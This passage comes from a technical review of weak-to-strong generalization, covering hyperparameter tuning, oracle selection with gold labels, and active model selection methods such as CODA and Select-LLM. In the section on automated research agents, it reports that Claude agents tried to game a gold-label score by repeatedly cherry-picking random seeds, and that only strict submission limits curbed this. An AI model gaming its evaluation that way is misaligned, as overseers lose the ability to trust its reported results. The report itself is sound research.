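| GPT-2, SciQ (science questions) | 46.0% | 61.0% |
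| GPT-2, BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 3.9% | −10.8% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 21.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 44.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 17.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 21.2% | 20.9% |

On SciQ, the confidence loss raises PGR by about 15 points with either supervisor. On BoolQ, it raises PGR by a similar amount with the better supervisor but lowers it by a similar amount with GPT-2, leaving the student less accurate than GPT-2 itself (62.2% against 64.9%). A researcher who used SciQ as the proxy task would have had no reason to expect this drop. The published figures have no error bars, so the smaller differences on CosmosQA may be noise.

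### Which labels chose the settings of recent methods

Several papers published since 2025 claim to improve weak-to-strong training without gold labels for the target task. The methods' training losses don't use those labels, but their hyperparameters may have been tuned on them.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* comes closest to real transfer from a task with known answers. Its method trains a classifier to predict whether the student can answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The classifier is trained on gold labels from a proxy task, the science questions in ARC, and these labels therefore help determine when the method relies on the weak supervisor.

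The researchers used AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5, to measure how well the classifier transferred. They compared a classifier trained on ARC with one trained on gold labels from the task itself.

| Task | Trained on the same task | Trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.921 | 0.893 |
| BoolQ | 0.851 | 0.790 |
| CosmosQA | 0.880 | 0.799 |
| Winogrande (commonsense reasoning) | 0.734 | 0.636 |
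| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.693 | 0.477 |

The classifier transferred well to other science questions but did no better than guessing on mathematics. Winogrande and GSM8K are also the hardest of the five for the student. This is worrying for the intended use, because the tasks with known answers will usually be the ones people find easier to check. But GSM8K differs from ARC in subject as well as difficulty, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the failure.

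The method's full results cover only SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA, the tasks where the classifier transferred best. The choice of proxy task mattered little on those tasks. Replacing ARC with CosmosQA or Winogrande kept the student's accuracy on SciQ between 89.8% and 90.7%, compared with 88.1% for plain training. The four other settings, such as the 0.8 threshold, had the same values in every experiment, so they were not tuned for each task separately. However, the researchers could have chosen them after seeing results on these benchmarks.

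The problem of bias in the supervisor's training data is closer to the one invariance methods address. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied image tasks such as Waterbirds, where the supervisor's training data, the student's unlabelled data, or both may contain few examples of the minority groups. Their remedy trains the student on weak labels, keeps the fraction p of items on which it is most confident, and trains it again on those with the loss

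$$\frac{1-P(\hat y)^q}{q}$$

Here P(ŷ) is the student's probability for the weak label. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. A larger q reduces the penalty for contradicting the supervisor. If the student gives the weak label a probability of 1%, cross-entropy is 4.6, while this loss with q = 0.7 is about 1.4.

Liu, Dong and Lei searched up to 14 combinations of p and q. The validation set they describe is 20% of their test split, which has gold labels and equal group sizes and comes to between 158 and 361 images, depending on the dataset. If they chose p and q on this set, they used oracle selection. Their method needs no group labels for training, but building a validation set with equal group sizes requires knowing the groups.

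Liu, Dong and Lei also used information about the groups to restrict the search. When the supervisor's data were unbalanced and the student's were balanced, they limited p to 0.6 or less so that the selection would filter out more of the minority groups. A researcher would have to know how unbalanced both datasets were to apply this rule. The method beat plain weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 comparisons, with average relative gains of 4% to 12% per dataset, but plain training had no p or q to tune.

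Their other experiments show that a choice that works on a proxy task can be wrong for the target. When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, adding minority examples to the student's unlabelled data increased the student's worst-group gain over its supervisor for 29 of 30 pairs of models and datasets. When the supervisor was trained on unbalanced data, balancing the student's data reduced that gain for 22 of 30. Their theory for regression predicts this, because the gain tends to shrink as the minority shares in the supervisor's and student's data move apart. The best mix of unlabelled data therefore depends on the mix the supervisor was trained on, which may differ between the proxy and the target.

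### Automated search against a gold-label score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues openly used gold labels far more heavily. They had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, look for better ways to train Qwen3-4B-Base on labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. The agents could not see the gold labels, but they could send predictions to a server that returned the PGR. They could do this as often as they liked, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had allowed 20 queries per search.

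On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the same dataset and reached 0.23. The agents also tried to game the score, for example by repeatedly cherry-picking random seeds. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed such tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

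In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Wen and colleagues then took two of the methods found on the chat data to mathematics and coding tasks, allowing new hyperparameter tuning but no changes to the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. Wen and colleagues attribute this failure to the second method's heavy reliance on the student's answers before training, which were much less accurate on code.

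These figures show that a method can transfer, but not that its settings can. If the new tuning used the same gold-label score as the rest of the experiment, the figures come from oracle selection on the new tasks. Even with the new tuning, one of the two methods failed on one of the two tasks, and a researcher with no gold labels for coding would not have known which method to use.

A further trial used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, on data about which chat answers are more helpful. The 0.5-point gain was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method in this trial the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, well below the best. They think the trial failed because the untrained model's preferences between pairs of answers were too weak to correct the labels, and they had tried only one simple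 way of measuring those preferences. A single trial is weak evidence of how often such methods transfer.

Anthropic suggests letting the agents test their ideas on several datasets during the search. The same advice applies to tuning λ. With several proxy tasks, a researcher can choose λ using all but one, apply it to the remaining task, and compare the accuracy with that of the best λ for that task. Repeating this for each proxy task shows how much accuracy is typically lost by reusing λ on a new task. The estimate holds for the target task only if its supervisors make the same kinds of mistakes as those on the proxy tasks.

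## What a small set of gold labels can settle

A setting that works on several proxy tasks may still be wrong for the target task. A few gold labels from the target can reveal this even when weak labels do not. The number needed depends on what the researcher wants to find out and on which items the labels cover.

### The one term that needs the truth

Take two trained students, s and s′, that give numerical predictions, and let f be the true answer to each item. Write ‖h‖² for the average of h(x)² over all items, and ⟨h, k⟩ for the average of h(x)k(x). The squared error of s is then ‖s‖² − 2⟨f, s⟩ + ‖f‖². Subtracting the same expression for s′ cancels ‖f‖² and leaves

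$$\|s-f\|^2-\|s'-f\|^2=\|s\|^2-\|s'\|^2-2\langle f,\,s-s'\rangle$$

A researcher can compute the first two terms by running the students on unlabelled items. Only the last term involves the truth.

Li and Cai use this identity to compare students trained on different mixtures of supervisors' labels. They do not apply it to hyperparameters, but it holds for any two fixed students, including those from a grid of penalty strengths and stopping times. Comparing each of K students on the grid with one reference student leaves at most K − 1 unknown numbers, and possibly far fewer. If every student on the grid is a blend of the same two students, for example because a higher λ only shifts weight from one pattern to another, a single number ranks them all. The average of the gold label times s(x) − s′(x) directly estimates each unknown number.

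For yes-or-no answers, items on which the two students agree don't affect the difference in their accuracy. If the students disagree on a share D of items, and student s is right on a share r of those, then s is more accurate by D(2r − 1). The researcher can measure D without labels, so only r has to be estimated from gold labels.

We cannot get the missing term from weak labels. A supervisor's labels are the truth plus an error, so a different truth with correspondingly different errors would give the same labels. Comparing supervisors does not help either, because the truth cancels when we subtract one supervisor's labels from another's.

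### Identical weak labels, opposite answers

Li and Cai constructed a case in which this ambiguity reverses the choice of student. Each item consists of three independent fair coin flips, u, z and v, each equal to 1 or −1. One supervisor's label is 2u + z + v and the other's is −2u + z − v. The truth is u/2 + v in one world and −u/2 − v in the other. Students can use u and z but not v, so the student trained on the first supervisor learns 2u + z and the student trained on the second learns −2u + z. The table gives squared errors.

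| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of an equal mixture | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Student of the best mixture | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Student trained on gold labels | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The items, weak labels and students are the same in both worlds, so unlabelled data can't tell them apart. Both students have ‖s‖² = 5, so the difference of 4 between their errors comes entirely from the term with f. The best mixture gives supervisor 1 a weight of 5/8 in the first world and 3/8 in the second. Li and Cai proved that any method that chooses a mixture without gold labels has an expected error at least 0.25 above the best mixture's in one of the two worlds. The equal mixture achieves exactly 0.25, so it has the best possible worst case.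 A researcher who has to pick one of the two single-supervisor students could pick the one whose error is 4 higher.

If these were the only two possible truths, one exact gold label would show which one holds, because every item's true answer has opposite signs under the two.

The table also shows that choosing the best student doesn't establish whether training helped. In the first world, supervisor 1's student is the better of the two students but has a larger error than supervisor 1. The choice between students depends on how the truth relates to u, while the comparison with the supervisor depends on how the truth relates to v, which the student cannot use. Answering both questions requires gold labels that are informative about both relationships.

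### When the supervisors' training is known

A researcher who knows how the supervisors were trained can sometimes recover part of the truth from their labels. Suppose the truth is a·u + b·v, and a supervisor is the best fit to it using u alone. Its labels are a·u, from which the researcher can recover a but not b. Without gold labels, the researcher can rank two students that differ only in how much they use u. If one of them also puts some weight on v, perhaps because its features mix u and v, the ranking depends on b.

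Li and Cai turned this into a general rule. They define a student's leakage as the part of its predictions that lies where no supervisor reveals the truth. They proved that the supervisors' labels are enough to decide every comparison between students exactly when all the students have the same leakage. This requires exact, linear training rules, such as least squares on known features. No such equations are available for language models, hand-written rules or people, and Li and Cai treat language-model supervisors as having no structure to exploit.

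Another assumption reduces the gap almost as much. Suppose there are at least three supervisors, and each supervisor's labels are a multiple of the truth plus an error that is uncorrelated with the predictions of students trained by the other supervisors. Then only one unknown number remains, however many supervisors there are. This assumption plays the same role as independence in the Dawid-Skene model, and errors shared between supervisors can violate it in the same way. Unlabelled data cannot confirm either this assumption or the training equations.

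### How the cost in gold labels grows

With n randomly chosen gold labels and no known structure, the expected excess error of the chosen mixture is proportional to (m − 1)/n, where m is the number of supervisors. If the training rules are known, a smaller number can replace m − 1. The error is also lower when the best choice is a single supervisor instead of a blend, because it then grows only with the logarithm of m. In simulations by Li and Cai, as m went from 2 to 512, the excess error times n, divided by the noise variance, rose from 0.50 to 7.11 for a single best supervisor and from 1 to 511 for a blend. Choosing one student from a grid of hyperparameters resembles the single-supervisor case, since the researcher does not need to blend students.

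Adding similar candidates does little to increase the number of gold labels needed. Li and Cai also simulated the task of deciding, for each supervisor, whether its student improves on it. Getting every answer right 90% of the time took 100 to 110 gold labels when the supervisors were duplicates, whether there were 2 or 256 of them. With independent supervisors, it took 175 labels for 2 and 749 for 256. A fine grid of λ values produces many near-duplicate students, so by analogy it should need far fewer labels than its size suggests.

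With enough gold labels, the researcher does better to train on them than to use them for choosing. To estimate how many labels this takes, Li and Cai start with the effective number of patterns a student would have to learn from the gold labels alone, subtract the number of unknowns in the choice, multiply by the noise variance, and divide by the excess error of the best mixture. For example, with 100 patterns, four supervisors (three unknowns), a noise variance of 1 and an excess error of 0.1, the estimate is about 97/0.1 = 970 labels. Zhu and colleagues reached this point with far fewer labels, probably because a pretrained language model has few patterns left to learn.

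These counts come from a narrow model with squared loss and a single linear learning method for all supervisors, with the penalty and stopping time fixed in advance. The gold labels cover random items, and all the experiments use synthetic data. Fine-tuning a language model is not linear in the labels, so the rates for mixtures may not hold for it, although the identity for two fixed students does.

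### Labelling where the students disagree

In the earlier blind-spot example, all three supervisors give the same wrong answer on 10% of items. The truthful student and the copier differ only on those items, so a random gold label has a 10% chance of distinguishing them. The researcher needs 29 random labels for at least a 95% chance of telling the two students apart. If the researcher first finds the items on which the students disagree, labeling one of those items is enough.

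Real students rarely differ this much. Suppose two students disagree on 4% of items, and the better one is right on three quarters of those. It is then two percentage points more accurate.

| | Blind-spot pair | Pair two points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which the students disagree | 10% | 4% |
| Share of those that the better student gets right | 100% | 75% |
| Random gold labels for a 95% chance of choosing correctly | 29 | about 270 |
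| Gold labels on disagreements for the same chance | 1 | 9 |

The items to label are those where the students disagree, rather than those where the supervisors disagree. In the blind-spot example, the supervisors disagree on 24.3% of items but are unanimous throughout the blind spot. A researcher who used every gold label on items where the supervisors disagree would find both students right each time, and so would not learn which one to keep.

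Targeted labels cannot reveal a mistake that every candidate has learned, because the candidates don't disagree about it, so some random labels are still necessary. If all the students have the blind spot, 29 random labels have a 95% chance of exposing at least one mistake, which would show that the list of candidates is inadequate.

Gold labels could also supply the supervisors' error rates, which several of the earlier scores need. In the blind-spot example, an error rate estimated from 100 random gold labels has a standard error of about four percentage points. Choosing the student whose disagreement with the supervisors is closest to this estimate would pick the truthful one about 90% of the time. Scoring the two students directly on the same 100 labels fails only if none of the labels falls in the blind spot, about one time in 38,000, so direct scoring is the better way to choose between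 students.

### Methods for choosing which items to label

Research on this problem is called active model selection. An early example is *Online Active Model Selection for Pre-trained Classifiers* (Karimi, 2020), where items arrive one at a time and the method requests a label only when it is likely to help distinguish the candidate models. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) starts from a fixed pool of unlabelled items and a small labelling budget. Its method keeps a probability that each model is the best, and multiplies it by (1 − ε)/ε whenever the model's prediction matches a gold label. With ε = 0.4, each correct answer raises a model's probability by half relative to models that were wrong.

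Two newer methods also use how the candidates' answers relate to one another. The one closest to tuning invariance methods is CODA, from Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*. It works as follows:

1. Combine all the candidates' predictions into a provisional answer for each item, and use these answers to make a first estimate of how often each candidate confuses one class with another.
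2. Compute the probability that each candidate is the most accurate.
3. For each unlabelled item, work out how much its label would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is best.
4. Get a gold label for the most useful item, update the estimates and return to step 2.

Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks. It found a model within one point of the best on over half of them with fewer than 25 labels, and on over 80% with fewer than 100. Four of the tasks come from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts between training and test data. Their candidates include models trained with IRM, group DRO and ordinary training, saved after every epoch, much like the models a researcher tuning an invariance method has to choose from. On all four, the model chosen using the benchmark's own validation sets is more than one point worse than the best.

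The table shows how many accuracy points the chosen model fell short of the best one, averaged over the first 100 labels. The figures are the published totals divided by 100. The middle column gives results for a simple rule that labels whichever item divides the whole pool most.

| Task | Random items | Items that divide the pool most | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
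| Satellite images (FMoW) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Cancer tissue (Camelyon17) | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 1.4 | 0.1 | 3.2 |

CODA beat random labelling on 22 of the 26 tasks, but on only two of these four. The simple rule beat random labelling on only 12 of the 26, even though targeted labels worked well in the two-student examples. Two students score the same on any item they agree on, so those items don't affect which one comes out ahead. When there are many students, the items that divide the pool most evenly are an unrepresentative sample. Suppose one student is right on the 5% of items that split the pool in half but wrong on another 15% that nearly all the others get right. Labelling only the evenly split items would make this student look best.

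Kay and colleagues traced CODA's two worst results to unbalanced classes. On CivilComments, the best model is right on 98% of the majority class but only 54% of the minority class, and CODA underestimated it at first. On CoLA, a set of sentences marked as grammatical or not, CODA overestimated how balanced the classes were, and after about 70 labels it chose a model that always gave the same answer. CODA's average shortfall on CoLA was 22 points. This is a particular risk for invariance methods because a student trained with too large a λ may also stop using its input.

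The first step can also reintroduce shared errors. If 19 of 20 students have copied the supervisors' blind spot, the provisional answers on those items are wrong, and the truthful student starts at a disadvantage that the gold labels then have to offset.

*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) presents Select-LLM, a method for models that write free text. It picks the question on which two candidates, drawn at random according to their current probabilities of being best, are most likely to differ, and that question is labeled next. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A question scores 0.32 if only the third candidate's answer differs, and 0.50 if only the first's does, so the method picks the second question. Each gold answer then raises the probability of the candidates whose answers resemble it.

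On 23 datasets, Select-LLM needed 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest competing method to identify the best model reliably. Its advantage is less certain with very few labels. On six datasets, it at first trailed a simpler rule that labels the questions on which the candidate models agree least. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, when Select-LLM had enough labels to find the best model in 70% of runs, the worst 5% of its runs picked a model at least 14.4% worse than the best. With the same number of labels on randomly chosen questions, that figure was 2.4%.

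Durmazkeser and colleagues assume that the gold answers are reliable and that the candidates and questions don't change during the search. Someone tuning λ would therefore have to train every model in the grid before asking for any labels. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) applies streaming methods to language models too.

A related method, active testing, chooses which items to label in order to estimate one model's accuracy. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports accurate estimates for language models and identifies the computation needed to choose the items as the main obstacle. Active testing suits a researcher who has already chosen a student and wants to know its accuracy. When Kay and colleagues adapted it to choose between models, it did worse than CODA on most tasks.

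### Using the same labels many times

The more candidates a researcher scores on a small validation set, the less reliable the best score becomes. Suppose 20 students are all 85% accurate, with independent mistakes, and a researcher scores them on 100 gold labels. The best of the 20 will score about 91% on average. If each training run also saves 50 checkpoints for early stopping, the best of the 1,000 candidates will score about 95%. Checkpoints from one run share most of their mistakes, so the best score would actually overstate accuracy by less than this. It still should not be reported as the student's accuracy, which has to be measured on labels that played no part in the choice.

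The effect on the choice itself is milder. If the list of candidates is fixed in advance, the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length, and going from 20 candidates to 1,000 multiplies that logarithm by only 2.3.

This no longer holds if the researcher uses each score to decide what to try next. For example, if a server reports a model's accuracy on 100 hidden yes-or-no labels, anyone can learn all 100 in 101 submissions by submitting a set of answers and then changing them one at a time, because each change raises or lowers the score depending on the label. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's query limit guards against this. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) applied the same limit to Colored MNIST, scoring only the last checkpoint of each run.

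Shortening the list first with a score that needs no gold labels is risky. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) tested a two-stage rule of this kind without any target labels. The rule keeps the 16 settings with the best pooled validation score, then picks the one with the best average when each source is left out in turn, after a deduction for variation. Results differed widely between datasets, targets and random seeds, and none of the rules tested gave a reliable gain on the target. Shortlisting is riskier still with weak labels. In the blind-spot example, the truthful student agrees least with the supervisors, so shortlisting would drop it first, and testing the remaining students on gold labels could not bring it back.

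### When only easy items have gold labels

Random gold labels can miss a rare kind of item altogether. If a kind of question makes up 1% of the data, 100 random labels contain no example of it 37% of the time, and 300 labels still miss it 5% of the time. Li and Cai give a formula for the resulting loss. Suppose items fall into separate cells, where cell ℓ has probability $p_\ell$ and the unknown part of the truth there can be as large as $B_\ell$. Even with perfectly accurate labels, the best possible method can have an excess error of

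$$\sum_\ell p_\ell\,B_\ell^2\,(1-p_\ell)^n$$

The last factor is the probability that none of the n random labels falls in the cell. It shrinks as n grows, but only if the labels are drawn from the same items the student will work on.

Gold labels may be missing where they would help most, because the answers people cannot check may be exactly those on which all the supervisors are wrong. If this blind spot contains only hard items and the researcher can label only easy ones, the truthful student and the copier give identical answers on every labelled item, so adding more easy labels cannot distinguish them. Their disagreement on unlabelled hard items would still show the researcher that there is a choice to make between them.

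Targeted labelling partly solves the problem. If nine labels can separate two students, a researcher can put a lot of money or time into each label, for example by paying several experts to work on one question for days or by waiting until an outcome is known. This assumes that the extra effort produces correct labels. If the labels on disputed items are wrong at random 25% of the time, the researcher needs about four times as many. If the experts make the same errors as the supervisors, their labels favour the copier, and collecting more of them makes the wrong choice more likely.

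Easy gold labels may be more useful for training. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that Mixtral-8x7B, a language model, did almost as well on college questions with ten third-grade examples in its prompt as with ten college examples. A model trained only on easy gold labels would not have learned from the weak supervisors. Its answers to hard questions are not gold labels, but they could serve as the independent supervisor D in the earlier example, provided the model doesn't make the weak supervisors' mistakes for other reasons. None of the experiments described here tested this.

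Somerstep and colleagues studied how gold labels from a separate source can make up for weak labels in the target. In their model, every answer depends on a hidden concept, and the source and target differ only in how common each concept is. Gold-labelled source data show the right answer under each concept, and weak target labels indicate how common each concept is in the target. They proved that neither kind of data is enough alone, and that an idealized procedure using both recovers the truth as the data grow. They say the procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The model also assumes that the source and target contain the same kinds of questions, so it does not cover a source with only easy questions.
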